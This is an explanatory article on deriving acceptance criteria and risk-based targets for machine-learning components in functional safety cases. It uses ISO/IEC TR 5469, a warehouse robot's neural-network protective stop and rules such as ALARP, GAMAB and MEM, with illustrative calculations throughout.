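# Acceptance criteria and acceptance arguments for AI components in safety cases

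## What a safety case for an AI component has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a defined use in a defined environment. Developers in nuclear power, aviation, petrochemicals and defence prepare one before a major decision, such as whether to put a system into service. A reviewer checks the case, and a regulator or company board then uses it to make the decision. Safety cases were developed for conventional engineering. More recently, engineers have started to use AI components for safety tasks. These are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from an AI model, usually one trained on data, and many of the arguments engineers make about ordinary software do not fit them. The main international guidance on this problem is *Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), a technical report that engineers usually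 call TR 5469.

### A robot that has to stop

One worked example in TR 5469 is a driverless platform that carries materials around an industrial warehouse. Its application side receives tasks over a wireless link and handles mapping, localisation and navigation. Its safety side provides functions such as emergency stop, protective stop, speed limitation and muting (the temporary suspension of a protective function). TR 5469 assumes that the application side cannot interfere with the safety side and that the safety functions do not depend on one another. Only the protective stop uses machine learning.

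That stop begins with cameras around the robot, which send images to a neural network. The network produces a depth image, in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour. Further software converts the depth image into a three-dimensional view of the scene and checks it for a safety violation, here a person in the robot's path. If the check finds one, a stop signal goes to the motor. Existing standards cover the validation of everything in this chain except the network and its depth image, so these are the difficult parts to validate.

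Call each occasion on which a person enters the robot's path an encounter, and an encounter in which the network fails to trigger the stop a dangerous miss. The network outputs distances, so a miss will typically be a wrong distance. A worker stands 2 metres ahead, the depth image puts her at 6 metres, and the check, working perfectly, finds the path clear. (These figures, like all figures for the robot, are illustrative.)

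### Risk and the function that reduces it

Functional safety has a fixed vocabulary, most of which ISO/IEC take from IEC 61508, the generic standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving robot. A hazardous event is one that may end in harm, such as the robot driving on towards a person. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so comparing a robot that bruises an ankle every month with one that crushes somebody once in fifty years requires putting both on the same scale.

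Safety then means freedom from risk that is not tolerable, which is much weaker than freedom from all risk. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context with the current state of the art. Several rules can set that level, including ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Whichever rule applies, calling the robot safe means that its estimated risk is no higher than a level somebody has accepted, so a safety case has to supply both the estimate and the accepted level.

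Good practice under IEC 61508 is to reduce risk first by safe design (a lighter, slower robot), then by guards and protective devices, and then by information for users. The protective stop belongs to the second category. It is a safety function, which means it brings a machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on such functions working correctly. Each function addresses only its specified event, so even a flawless protective stop does not protect against a pallet sliding off the robot's back.

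### Claims, argument and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. For the robot, the scope might be operation in one indoor warehouse with dry floors, at up to 1.5 metres per second. The objective is to keep the risk of striking a person tolerable. Test results and data records are evidence, and the argument explains why that evidence is relevant and sufficient.

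According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case is distinctive because it argues about outcomes. "We tested the network with the best available techniques" describes a process but doesn't establish whether the robot is safe enough. The developer also bears the burden of proof, since a reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s had discredited the older practice of following product design rules, which gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. Some critics argue that safety cases create false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though practitioners mostly believe it does.

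A long argument is hard to follow in prose, so engineers often draw it. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and its current definition is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). It has six main elements:

| Element | Shape | Role | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The protective stop keeps the risk of striking a person tolerable |
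| Strategy | Parallelogram | How sub-claims support a claim | Argue over each link from camera to motor |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Report of tests on recorded encounters |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that fixes the scope | Floor plan and permitted speeds |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement deliberately left unsupported | People in the aisles walk and do not run |
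| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a claim or strategy | Each link has a defined input and output |

Arrows with solid heads lead from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads attach context, assumptions and justifications. The notation allows no loops, so a claim cannot end up supporting itself. By placing several sub-claims under one claim, the author asserts that together they are enough to establish it.

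This assertion is easy to get wrong. Suppose the sub-claims are that the cameras deliver usable images, that the depth image is accurate, and that the check and the motor respond correctly. All of them could be true and the robot could still hit someone, because none of them concerns time. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 0.75 metres during half a second of processing, before it starts to brake. Drawing the argument makes such a gap easier to spot but does not close it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states explicitly that using GSN does nothing to establish that an argument is true.

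### How ordinary software gets accepted

Egawa and Mariani's 2022 presentation on the draft of TR 5469, *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, distinguishes between fault, error and failure in the standard way. A fault is an abnormal condition that may reduce a unit's ability to do its job, such as a scratched lens. An error is a discrepancy between a computed value and the true one, such as a computed distance of 6 metres when the true distance is 2. A failure is the loss of the required function, such as a robot not stopping when it should.

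Safety engineers distinguish two kinds of failure and treat them very differently. A random hardware failure occurs when a part wears out or breaks at an unpredictable time, but the failure rate across many parts is steady enough to measure. If a relay fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, its chance of doing so in a year of 8,760 hours is about 8,760 × 10⁻⁷, or 0.0009. If there are two such relays, either of which can cut the power, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same year is about 0.0009², which is less than one in a million.

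A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design mistake, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation removes it. Software failures are systematic. If a program mishandles a certain input, two copies of it will both mishandle that input, so duplicating the program does not square the failure probability as it did for relays.

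Part 7 of IEC 61508 describes techniques for controlling random hardware failures in one annex and techniques for avoiding systematic failures in another (IEC, 2010). Part 3, which covers software, sets out the phases of development and the activities in each. It also includes measures and techniques graded by the systematic capability required, which is roughly the degree of confidence needed that design mistakes will not defeat the function (IEC, 2010). The standard has four safety integrity levels and, according to Electronic Specifier's *Certifying Industrial Systems Using IEC 61508*, recommends a given practice more strongly at higher levels. The practices include tracing every requirement forward into the design and the tests, restricting the programming language to a safer subset, limiting the use of pointers, and running tests until they have exercised every statement and branch of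 the code.

Nobody can calculate how many mistakes a team has left in its code, so the developer shows that the team followed practices that prevent or expose mistakes. This argument is only as strong as the link between those practices and fewer dangerous faults. For conventional software, decades of experience support that link.

### Why the argument breaks for a trained model

A wrong distance from the depth network is a systematic failure because nothing has worn out, the same image gives the same wrong distance on every robot in the fleet, and the remedy is to change the model. The software measures should therefore apply, and they do apply to part of the component. ISO/IEC go through them one by one and find that the coding rules, for instance, suit the libraries that carry out the calculations but are very difficult to apply to the model. Correct library code does not prevent errors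 caused by bad weights.

Clause 9.2 of TR 5469 explains the problem under five headings, the first of which is the lack of a specification written in advance. In a conventional program that stops for anything closer than 1.5 metres, a reviewer can find the requirement and the line of code that implements it. For the depth network, the choice of training images and the loss function (the formula that scores its mistakes during training) take the place of the requirement. No written statement says how the network should treat a worker kneeling to tape a box, for example. The 200,000 training images may include 40 of kneeling people or none, and a reviewer has no written specification in which a missing posture would show up as a gap. Existing standards for protective sensors partly fill this gap by defining person detection in measurable terms, whatever the technology. They may require, for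 instance, that a certain number of pixels return a value within a stated tolerance. These definitions specify the output but do not list the people and scenes for which it has to be right.

Engineers also cannot check one behaviour at a time. Ordinarily, a hazard analysis produces a list of risks, each risk gets its own mitigation, and the designers keep the mitigations from interfering with one another so that each can be tested separately. But suppose the depth network misjudges distances on wet floors, and the team adds 5,000 images of wet floors and retrains it. Misses on wet floors fall, but misses of people in dark overalls rise from 2 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000, because training adjusted the same weights for both. The earlier test results for dark overalls do not apply to the retrained model.

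Testing also covers less. A tester who reads "if distance is below 1.5, stop" knows that the program treats all shorter distances alike, so a test at 1.4 and another at 1.6 can represent many others. A deep network typically has no such branches and runs the same arithmetic on every image. One photograph of an empty corridor therefore achieves 100% statement coverage, which takes real work in conventional code, without testing how the network handles people. ISO/IEC attribute the difficulty to most data-driven models lacking the rough match between the structure of the problem and the structure of the code that ordinary software has.

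Such models are deterministic, so the same image always gives the same depth image, but their outputs can still be unpredictable. Two consecutive frames might differ only by the flicker of a lamp, yet the model could place the worker at 2 metres in one and at 5.5 metres in the other. An engineer could reproduce both results but could not have predicted the second from the first. Tests that rely on knowing how the program works internally are therefore much less useful here.

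The last problem is drift. Training data reflect when and where they were collected. If the team photographed the warehouse in summer and the company hands out dark winter jackets in November, the evidence about the network is out of date even though the network has not changed. Teams usually respond by retraining the network, which again raises the question of what else the training has changed.

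Conventional software has some of these problems too, since it also runs in conditions its developers never imagined. Unlike an AI component, however, a conventional design has written requirements, where a reviewer can look for the bad assumption, and separate parts, where an engineer can repair it.

Standards bodies are only now revising functional safety standards to cover AI. In 2022 two specialists at Germany's Institute for Occupational Safety and Health wrote, in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, that IEC 61508 contained no usable information on AI. The edition in force dates from 2010. IEC registered the final draft of a new part 3 for approval in June 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. A draft scope published by BSI, the British standards body, extends the standard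 to AI software that existing methods cover only partly, provided developers meet the additional requirements of a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The third part of that specification was at the committee-draft stage in April 2026.

### Good enough, and for what

If engineers could read the trained network and explain its behaviour completely, they could in theory treat it like ordinary software. ISO/IEC regard this as generally harder than judging the component indirectly, from how the team gathered the data, trained the model and tested it, and from how the model runs in service. Each of these steps needs an acceptance criterion, which defines what counts as good enough. The criterion is often a metric with a threshold, such as at most one dangerous miss per 10,000 encounters.

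It is harder to show why meeting all these criteria makes the risk from the robot acceptable. A threshold's effect on safety depends on conditions in the warehouse. With 200 encounters a day, a network that only just meets this threshold will produce a dangerous miss every 50 days on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on how fast the robot is moving, whether the person can step aside or something else stops the robot, and how much risk the people responsible have agreed to tolerate.

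## Deriving acceptance criteria from desirable properties

Clauses 6 and 7 of TR 5469 describe how to derive acceptance criteria, and Annex B applies the procedure to a car and the warehouse robot. The engineer first classifies the AI component by its role and by how far existing standards can cover it. If they cover it only in part, the engineer then derives pass/fail criteria from broad properties such as robustness. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) adopts the text of TR 5469 word for word.

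### Sorting by role and by technology

ISO/IEC call the role a usage level and define six of them:

| Usage level | Position of the AI technology | Case from the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside a safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | The depth network behind the protective stop |
| A2 | Inside a safety-related system, where it cannot make such decisions | A network that diagnoses dirty camera lenses |
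| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | An AI tool that drafts code for the stop check |
| B2 | Only in development, for a function that cannot make such decisions | An AI tool that drafts code for the camera fault log |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A route planner that avoids busy aisles |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough segregation to have no effect on it | A stock-counting network on a separate computer |

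TR 5469 itself puts the depth network at A1. The other cases are illustrative.

The Level C route planner never triggers a stop, but it affects safety by changing how often the robot needs one. Suppose it cuts encounters from 200 to 100 a day. At one dangerous miss per 10,000 encounters, the average gap between misses grows from 50 days to 100. A planner update that sends the robot back through the packing area would undo this gain, even with the safety function unchanged.

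ISO/IEC allow only learning that ends before the system goes into service, except at level D. The depth network therefore cannot keep adjusting its weights while the robot works. If it did, the test results would soon no longer apply to it.

The sorting also uses the technology class. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the technology using existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards achieve only part of the necessary risk reduction, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the rest. In Class III, the existing standards do not work, and no known methods satisfy the properties that the technology needs.

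Knowing that a component uses AI is not enough to determine its class under TR 5469. Suppose a program uses test runs to fit a formula with three coefficients for the robot's braking distance. An engineer can compare each coefficient with the physics of braking, and could then treat the model as Class I. One component can also have parts in different classes. The library code that carries out a neural network's arithmetic is Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

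Technology class and usage level together determine where new acceptance criteria have to come from. For Class I technology, the engineer can use the risk reduction concepts in existing standards. For Class II technology at levels A1 to C, the engineer has to assemble what ISO/IEC call an "appropriate set of requirements". The derivation in clause 7 is for this case. For Class III technology at the same levels, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate set of properties and methods when they published the report in January 2024. At level D the class makes no difference, so a team can still use a Class III model if a conventional laser scanner takes over the stopping function and the model only counts pallets.

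The classification gives a team limited guidance. ISO/IEC use the same phrase, "appropriate set of requirements", for all five levels from A1 to C, so a team cannot tell from the level how much less it needs for a lens diagnostic than for a stop. A network belongs to Class II if suitable methods exist for its properties, which a team can only find out by carrying out the derivation. ISO/IEC follow the same order, putting both example networks in Class II on the grounds that methods for the properties are available. A team's initial classification is therefore a guess. On a strict reading, a single necessary property with no method to satisfy it would move the network to Class III.

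### Three stages and a four-step chain

ISO/IEC divide the making and running of an AI system into data acquisition, knowledge induction, and the processing and generation of outputs. Knowledge induction, which includes training, means learning from data and human knowledge. For the robot, the stages are gathering images, training the depth network with help from warehouse and AI experts, and turning live images into distances.

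The division is a simplified version of a diagram in ISO/IEC 22989, the general standard for AI concepts and terminology. It does not describe a life cycle, so it has no stage for deciding what the robot is for or for taking it out of service. ISO/IEC use it to add a data perspective, which conventional safety work lacks. Their diagram also leaves out feedback, such as when workers learn that the robot always stops and begin to step in front of it more casually, which changes the robot's future inputs.

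Within each stage, the engineer follows a chain with four links:

1. A desirable property is a quality that the stage should have.
2. A topic is a concrete question about that property.
3. A method is a way of answering the question.
4. An acceptance criterion is the condition under which the answer counts as good enough.

Robustness, for example, here means that disturbances to the input do not disrupt the output. One topic is whether dust on the lens makes people appear further away than they are. One way to test this is to add dust of known density to 2,000 test images and compare the network's distance estimates with laser measurements. The acceptance criterion might be that the network never places a person more than 0.15 metres too far away while dust covers less than 10% of the lens.

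The 0.15 metres comes from the robot's speed and brakes. At full speed the robot covers 0.75 metres during processing, and braking takes perhaps another 0.6 metres. It therefore needs 1.35 metres to stop. If the check triggers at 1.5 metres, 0.15 metres remain for errors in the measured distance. At half the speed, the processing distance falls to about 0.38 metres and the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed, to 0.15 metres. The margin is then almost a metre, so a network that fails on the fast robot could pass on the slow one. (All these figures are illustrative.)

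Once the engineer has a set of such criteria, the overall acceptance argument must show that the criteria agree with a general rule for tolerable risk, such as ALARP.

### Which properties the two examples use

The car in Annex B has a mission layer and a protection layer. The mission layer perceives the surroundings, plans routes and controls steering and braking, while the protection layer provides safety functions such as a protective stop. The example covers only the camera, the deep neural network that processes its images, and the monitors attached to them. It excludes radar, lidar and the software that combines sensor data. Like the robot's depth network, the car's network is at level A1.

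ISO/IEC pick seven properties for the car and six for the robot, and assign each to one or more stages. The table shortens the stage names to data, learning and output:

| Property | A question it raises | Stages for the car | Stages for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | How can anyone specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image? | Learning, output | Data, learning, output |
| Domain shift | What if the place of use differs from the training environment? | Learning, output | Learning, output |
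| Robustness | Can small disturbances change the output? | Data, output | Data, output |
| Interpretability | Can people understand the results? | Output | Learning, output |
| Generalisation | Can the network interpolate between the inputs it has seen? | Output | Not listed |
| Diversity | How different do redundant networks have to be? | Data, learning, output | Not listed |
| Confidence | How should the system use the network's confidence levels? | Output | Not listed |
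| Verifiability | How can engineers assess the network's performance? | Not listed | Learning, output |
| Explainability | Do engineers understand the model's parts and the reasons for its design? | Not listed | Learning |

The label "explainability" in the last row is a slip. ISO/IEC call this property transparency in the text of the robot example, and explainability only in the accompanying table. In Clause 8 of the same report, transparency means that the relevant people can get appropriate information about a system's internal processes, while explainability means that the system can express the important factors behind a result in a way people understand. The robot question is much closer to transparency. The distinction matters because a design document could satisfy a transparency criterion without explaining why the network overlooked a particular worker.

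Only four of the nine properties appear in both examples, and ISO/IEC do not explain the differences. A warehouse robot's network presumably must generalise to people it has never seen, just as a car's does. ISO/IEC describe both examples as non-exhaustive and leave the choice of properties to each project, which is reasonable for a document that covers every industry. But if a project omits a property, it will derive no criterion for it, and no later step will reveal the omission. The safety case therefore needs a separate argument that the list is sufficient, for instance by tracing each way the depth network could cause a collision to at least one property.

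### The car: specifying images and labels

For the car, TR 5469 works through specifiability during knowledge induction and divides it into two topics.

To specify the data set, the engineer has to decide how many images the team needs, what they should contain (object classes, weather, geography and background) and how to divide them between training, validation and testing. The indicators for this specification are the data set's coverage and distribution. In ISO/IEC's sample statement, the images show different types of road in different weather, and the team collects them in daytime. ISO/IEC list two methods, manual curation and active learning, in which the model helps select the images that people should label next.

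A reviewer could check this sample statement by opening the data set, but the statement is very easy to satisfy. A data set with 99,990 images of dry roads and 10 of snowy ones also shows different weather. The statement also specifies daytime images, which cannot support a claim about night driving. The safety case must therefore restrict the car to daylight, or the team must collect images taken at night, though ISO/IEC do not mention this.

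The other topic is the labelling policy, which covers, for example, how to label partly hidden objects and how many people label the same data. In the sample policy, two annotators independently mark the lane boundaries in each image pixel by pixel, and a third relabels a random 10%. ISO/IEC give these figures as examples and do not say why two annotators or 10% would be enough.

The policy makes disagreement measurable but doesn't specify how much is acceptable. Suppose the data set has 100,000 images. The third annotator looks at 10,000 and finds serious errors in 150, or 1.5%, which suggests about 1,500 bad labels in the whole set. The team might keep these labels if the errors are lane boundaries drawn a few pixels too wide, but if boundaries are missing, mostly on wet roads at dusk, it should probably relabel all images taken in those conditions. To turn the policy into an acceptance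 criterion, the engineer has to define a serious error, set a limit for such errors, and decide whether the limit applies to the whole data set or to each condition.

### The robot: checking distances

For the robot, ISO/IEC discuss verifiability at the output stage under four topics. The most basic is how to assess the network's performance. The engineer must define a correct output for a given input and the range of inputs to evaluate, and can then use indicators at the pixel, image, sequence and data set levels. ISO/IEC do not define an indicator for any of these levels.

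Indicators at one level are not enough. Suppose a kneeling worker fills 3,000 of the 307,200 pixels in the 640 × 480 depth image. If the network puts her 4 metres too far away and gets everything else right, 99% of the pixels are still correct. An image-level indicator would catch this error because it could measure whether the check finds the person.

An image-level score does not determine how often the robot fails to stop. Suppose the network overlooks the person in 2% of images, and the robot takes five images before it is too late to brake. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing her in all five is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. But if her posture causes the errors, for example because she is kneeling, they will probably affect all five images alike, and the robot could miss her in as many as 2% of encounters. If the limit is one dangerous miss per 10,000 encounters, a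 network with independent errors meets it easily, while one with the same image-level score but posture-related errors could exceed it by a factor of 200. A sequence-level indicator is needed to distinguish the two. The data-set-level indicator then combines the results from all the encounters tested, so its value also depends on how many of them involve kneeling.

The engineer also relates these results to existing standards for safety sensors by tracing each performance requirement in those standards to a requirement on the network. The evidence is a traceability or mapping document.

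The third topic is errors in the verification process itself. ISO/IEC are particularly concerned about factors that cause trouble only in combination. Suppose engineers identify six conditions, including lighting and clothing, with four settings each. If they start from a normal scene and change one condition at a time, they test 19 of 4,096 combinations. The network might handle dark overalls in good light and bright vests in dim light, yet fail on dark overalls in dim light. ISO/IEC suggest varying several factors together, analysing randomly varied tests statistically, having an independent party carry out the verification, and evaluating the tools. They also list a process FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis), a systematic search for ways a process can go wrong.

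Finally, the team has to know when verification is complete. ISO/IEC ask for decisions about the amount and type of verification data, how often to repeat the tests and refresh the data, and when to stop. They list predetermined stopping criteria as evidence. Fixing the rule beforehand prevents a team from repeatedly checking the results and stopping as soon as they look good, but the rule can still be inadequate. For example, a team that planned to stop after 500 images would learn very little about a failure expected once in 10,000 encounters.

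### Where the derivation stops short

For both the car and the robot, ISO/IEC list 12 combinations of property and stage and work through one. They state that the same analysis applies to the robot's other properties but do not show it. Their conclusion that both networks belong to Class II depends on methods being available for every property, so readers have to take most of its support on trust.

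The last step of the derivation is the least developed. The car table has a column for indicators and the robot table has one for "compliance criteria", but neither contains a limit that a network could fail to meet. Many of the robot's compliance criteria are documents or activities, such as test plans and tool qualification, and a team could produce all of them for a network that regularly overlooks people. The confusion between indicators and criteria goes back at least to the draft stage, when Egawa and Mariani put acceptance criteria and performance indicators under a single heading. An indicator specifies what to measure. To turn it into an acceptance criterion, the engineer must add a limit, the conditions under which the limit applies, and a reason for choosing it.

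ISO/IEC reasonably sets no single threshold, since none could suit every machine. A limit that makes sense for a light platform moving at walking pace would be unsafe for a lorry. But this means two teams could follow the procedure correctly for the same robot and choose limits that differ by a factor of ten.

Sector standards are better placed to supply numbers. The Chinese state outlet China.org.cn reported in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026) that experts from China and the United States will jointly lead a new international standard on AI safety in vehicles. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said in the article that the standard's main aim is to establish quantitative indicators and risk controls. His example was a failure rate of at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours, which developers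 would then divide among AI subsystems and driving scenarios. The project has only just received approval, so this figure shows the intended approach and is not yet a requirement.

The boundaries between the stages cause a different problem. In the car example, the specification of the data set comes under knowledge induction, although an engineer looking for criteria on training data would naturally start with data acquisition. Specifiability does not apply to data acquisition at all in that example, but it applies to all three stages in the robot example. This may be because data acquisition corresponds to "inputs" in ISO/IEC 22989 and so also includes the images that a camera delivers in service, but ISO/IEC do not say this.

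Generalisation appears only at the output stage, although it depends largely on training and engineers measure it before release. Neither example lists robustness under knowledge induction, but Annex C of TR 5469 includes adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it, among the measures for robustness. A team that looked only at the stages ISO/IEC selected could finish training without a criterion for either property.

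Other schemes divide the criteria differently. *Output Type Before Quality* (2026), which derives criteria for judging explanation methods in automated driving, combines several road-vehicle and machine-learning sources into seven stages with 19 criteria. Data management is a separate stage with three criteria, and the last two stages, runtime monitoring and incident investigation, have seven between them. These two stages fill a gap in TR 5469, where engineers identify and confirm the acceptance criteria during development. If winter jackets make the robot's evidence out of date in November, a criterion that it met in August will not reveal the problem, so the engineer has to add one that applies in service.

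ISO/IEC allow several stages to share properties, topics and methods, so the overlaps are not errors. It seems safest to use the stages to help find questions, and to check each property against all three stages before deciding that it does not apply.

### A report without requirements

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes properties, risks and methods but sets no requirements for developers. Its annexes, including both examples, are informative. A manufacturer can use the report to structure a safety case but cannot offer compliance with it as proof of safety. When ISO/IEC wrote it, some functional safety standards explicitly prohibited AI.

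ISO/IEC TS 22440 is to provide the requirements. *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*, BSI's original proposal for the specification, states that existing cross-industry standards do not comprehensively cover safety-critical AI, which makes such AI hard for industries to adopt. The proposal also notes that ISO/PAS 8800, the road-vehicle document on AI safety, had already drawn on TR 5469. According to BSI, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the new specification.

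ISO/IEC divided what began as a single document into three parts. On 6 May 2024 they registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which will contain the requirements, and Part 2, which will give guidance. DIN, the German standards body, lists both as projects with a start date of 26 February 2025. Part 3 will provide examples of application, and the comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026 according to ISO, or 10 April according to IEC. Until Part 1 appears, a developer who follows the TR 5469 procedure must justify the choice of criteria and every limit in them.

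## System risk criteria and the target they set for the component

So far, the limit of one dangerous miss per 10,000 encounters has been an arbitrary number. To justify it, an engineer has to work back from a rule about the whole robot's risk. The text of TR 5469 that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted names ALARP, MEM, GAMAB and PRB (positive risk balance) as examples of such rules. But it gives no definition or number for any of them, and its list of abbreviations omits PRB.

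These rules differ in what they weigh the risk against. ALARP weighs the risk against the cost of reducing it further, and GAMAB compares it with the risk from the system already in use. MEM compares it with the risk of death that people face anyway, and positive risk balance compares it with the harm humans cause when doing the same job.

### ALARP

ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") comes from British law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered whether securing the roof and sides of an underground mine road was reasonably practicable. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), quotes the court's test, which weighs the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety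 at Work etc. Act 1974 turned this into a general duty to reduce risks "so far as reasonably practicable", and HSE applies the same tests to both phrases.

The court's test has no upper limit, so on its own it would allow a very high risk that was very expensive to reduce. In February 1988, after Sir Frank Layfield's report on the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, HSE published a document on the tolerability of nuclear risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the approach to other industries. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable in all but exceptional cases. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A risk between these limits is tolerable only if it is ALARP.

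HSE has no formula for deciding when costs are grossly disproportionate to benefits. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE submitted to the Sizewell B inquiry. Under these, costs can be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At £1,336,800 per death prevented (2003 values), plus smaller sums for injuries, eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. With a factor of ten, it might be reasonably practicable for the company to spend up to about £93,000.

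HSE expects companies to start from established good practice. They cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk, or to justify departing from good practice unless the alternative is unequivocally at least as effective. Warehouse vehicles commonly detect people with a safety-rated laser scanner, so a developer who wants to use cameras and a neural network instead has to show that they protect people at least as well, even if they are cheaper.

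### GAMAB, MEM and positive risk balance

GAMAB stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good", and comes from French rail transport. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes it as a requirement that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. The word "overall" allows designers to trade one hazard against another. For example, a new robot could miss kneeling workers more often than the old one if its lower speed prevented at least as much harm elsewhere. GAMAB sets no fixed numerical limit. The limit comes from the accident record of the existing system, so a machine with no predecessor has no obvious limit.

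MEM, or minimum endogenous mortality, does set a numerical limit. The European railway standard EN 50126 (1999) starts from the age group with the lowest death rate, children aged 5 to 15 in developed countries, and puts their risk of death at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year, excluding illness and congenital conditions. As usually applied, MEM allows a new technical system to add at most 5% of this, or 10⁻⁵, which is one death a year per 100,000 people exposed. The 5% allows for a person being exposed to about 20 such systems. MEM requires neither an earlier system for comparison nor a monetary value for a human life. But it gives a developer no reason to reduce risk below the limit, even if a £50 part would halve the remaining risk.

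Positive risk balance became prominent through Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. Under the rule in its 2017 report, automated vehicles may be licensed only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. The rule sets no minimum improvement, so 1% less harm would satisfy it. Applying it also requires a good estimate of the harm humans cause under the same conditions, which is hard to get for a warehouse where drivers rarely report near misses.

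### One fleet under each rule

Suppose a warehouse runs 20 robots for 5,000 hours a year each. Each robot has a back-up sensor that catches most of the network's dangerous misses, but one miss per million operating hours gets past it. The fleet runs for 100,000 hours a year, so it has an average of 0.1 uncaught misses a year. If 1 in 100 of these kills someone, the fleet causes 0.001 deaths a year. Shared equally among 20 workers, this is an annual risk of 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 20,000, for each of them.

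The warehouse's older robots, which used laser scanners, caused an estimated 0.0004 deaths a year. The human-driven trucks before them caused 0.004. Padded bumpers would prevent 90% of the deaths from the new fleet and would cost £30,000 over ten years. (All these figures are illustrative.)

| Rule | Limit for this fleet | Result without bumpers |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's upper limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 per worker per year | Pass |
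| ALARP | Adopt any measure that costs up to 3 times its benefit | Fail |
| GAMAB, against the older robots | 0.0004 deaths a year | Fail |
| MEM | 1 in 100,000 per person per year | Fail |
| Positive risk balance, against human drivers | 0.004 deaths a year | Pass |

The ALARP result depends on whether the cost of the bumpers is grossly disproportionate to their benefit. They would prevent 0.0009 deaths a year, or 0.009 over ten years, which is worth about £12,000 at HSE's 2003 value for preventing a death. They cost 2.5 times that. With a factor of three for workers, this is not grossly disproportionate, so the warehouse has to fit them. Counting the injuries they prevent would strengthen the case for fitting them.

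With bumpers, the fleet causes 0.0001 deaths a year and each worker's risk falls to 5 × 10⁻⁶. The fleet now meets GAMAB and MEM too. It passes the ALARP test as far as bumpers are concerned, but the risk is still above 1 in a million, so the warehouse has to consider other measures. The fleet met these criteria without any improvement to the network, so a developer who can make collisions less harmful may not need a better network.

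### Baselines, averages and rare accidents

Even without bumpers, the new fleet is four times safer than human-driven trucks, but it is two and a half times as dangerous as the robots it replaced. The manager can cite the first comparison and a union representative the second, and GAMAB and positive risk balance do not determine which is right. If the baseline moves with each new version, risk can also rise across a whole industry without anybody detecting it, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as a "boiling frog" dynamic. If tests cannot detect a 5% increase and every version is 5% riskier than the last, ten versions raise risk by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

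Fixing the baseline and its date before measuring the new system, and adding an absolute limit such as MEM, partly solves the problem. The parties may still disagree about which baseline is fair, but the developer can no longer pick one after seeing the results, and the absolute limit restricts how far the drift can go.

US aviation limits failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one per billion flight hours, but developers of general-purpose AI often have no such limit. Frontier AI developers usually rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance at which the developer has to add specified safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk and often leave out external factors, such as who might misuse the model, that affect how likely and how severe the harm would be. This makes it harder to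 justify a particular safeguard or to decide how strong it needs to be. The robot's developer has an easier task because the hazardous event is specific and an engineer can count encounters.

Another objection is that an average doesn't show how the risk is distributed among workers. With bumpers, the average worker's risk is 5 × 10⁻⁶, half the MEM limit. But suppose one packer works where the robots turn and accounts for half of all encounters. Her risk is 5 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the average and five times the limit. In a circular for its inspectors, HSE (2025) judges individual risk for a hypothetical person at greatest risk. On that basis the fleet fails MEM again, and the cheapest remedy is probably to move the packing station.

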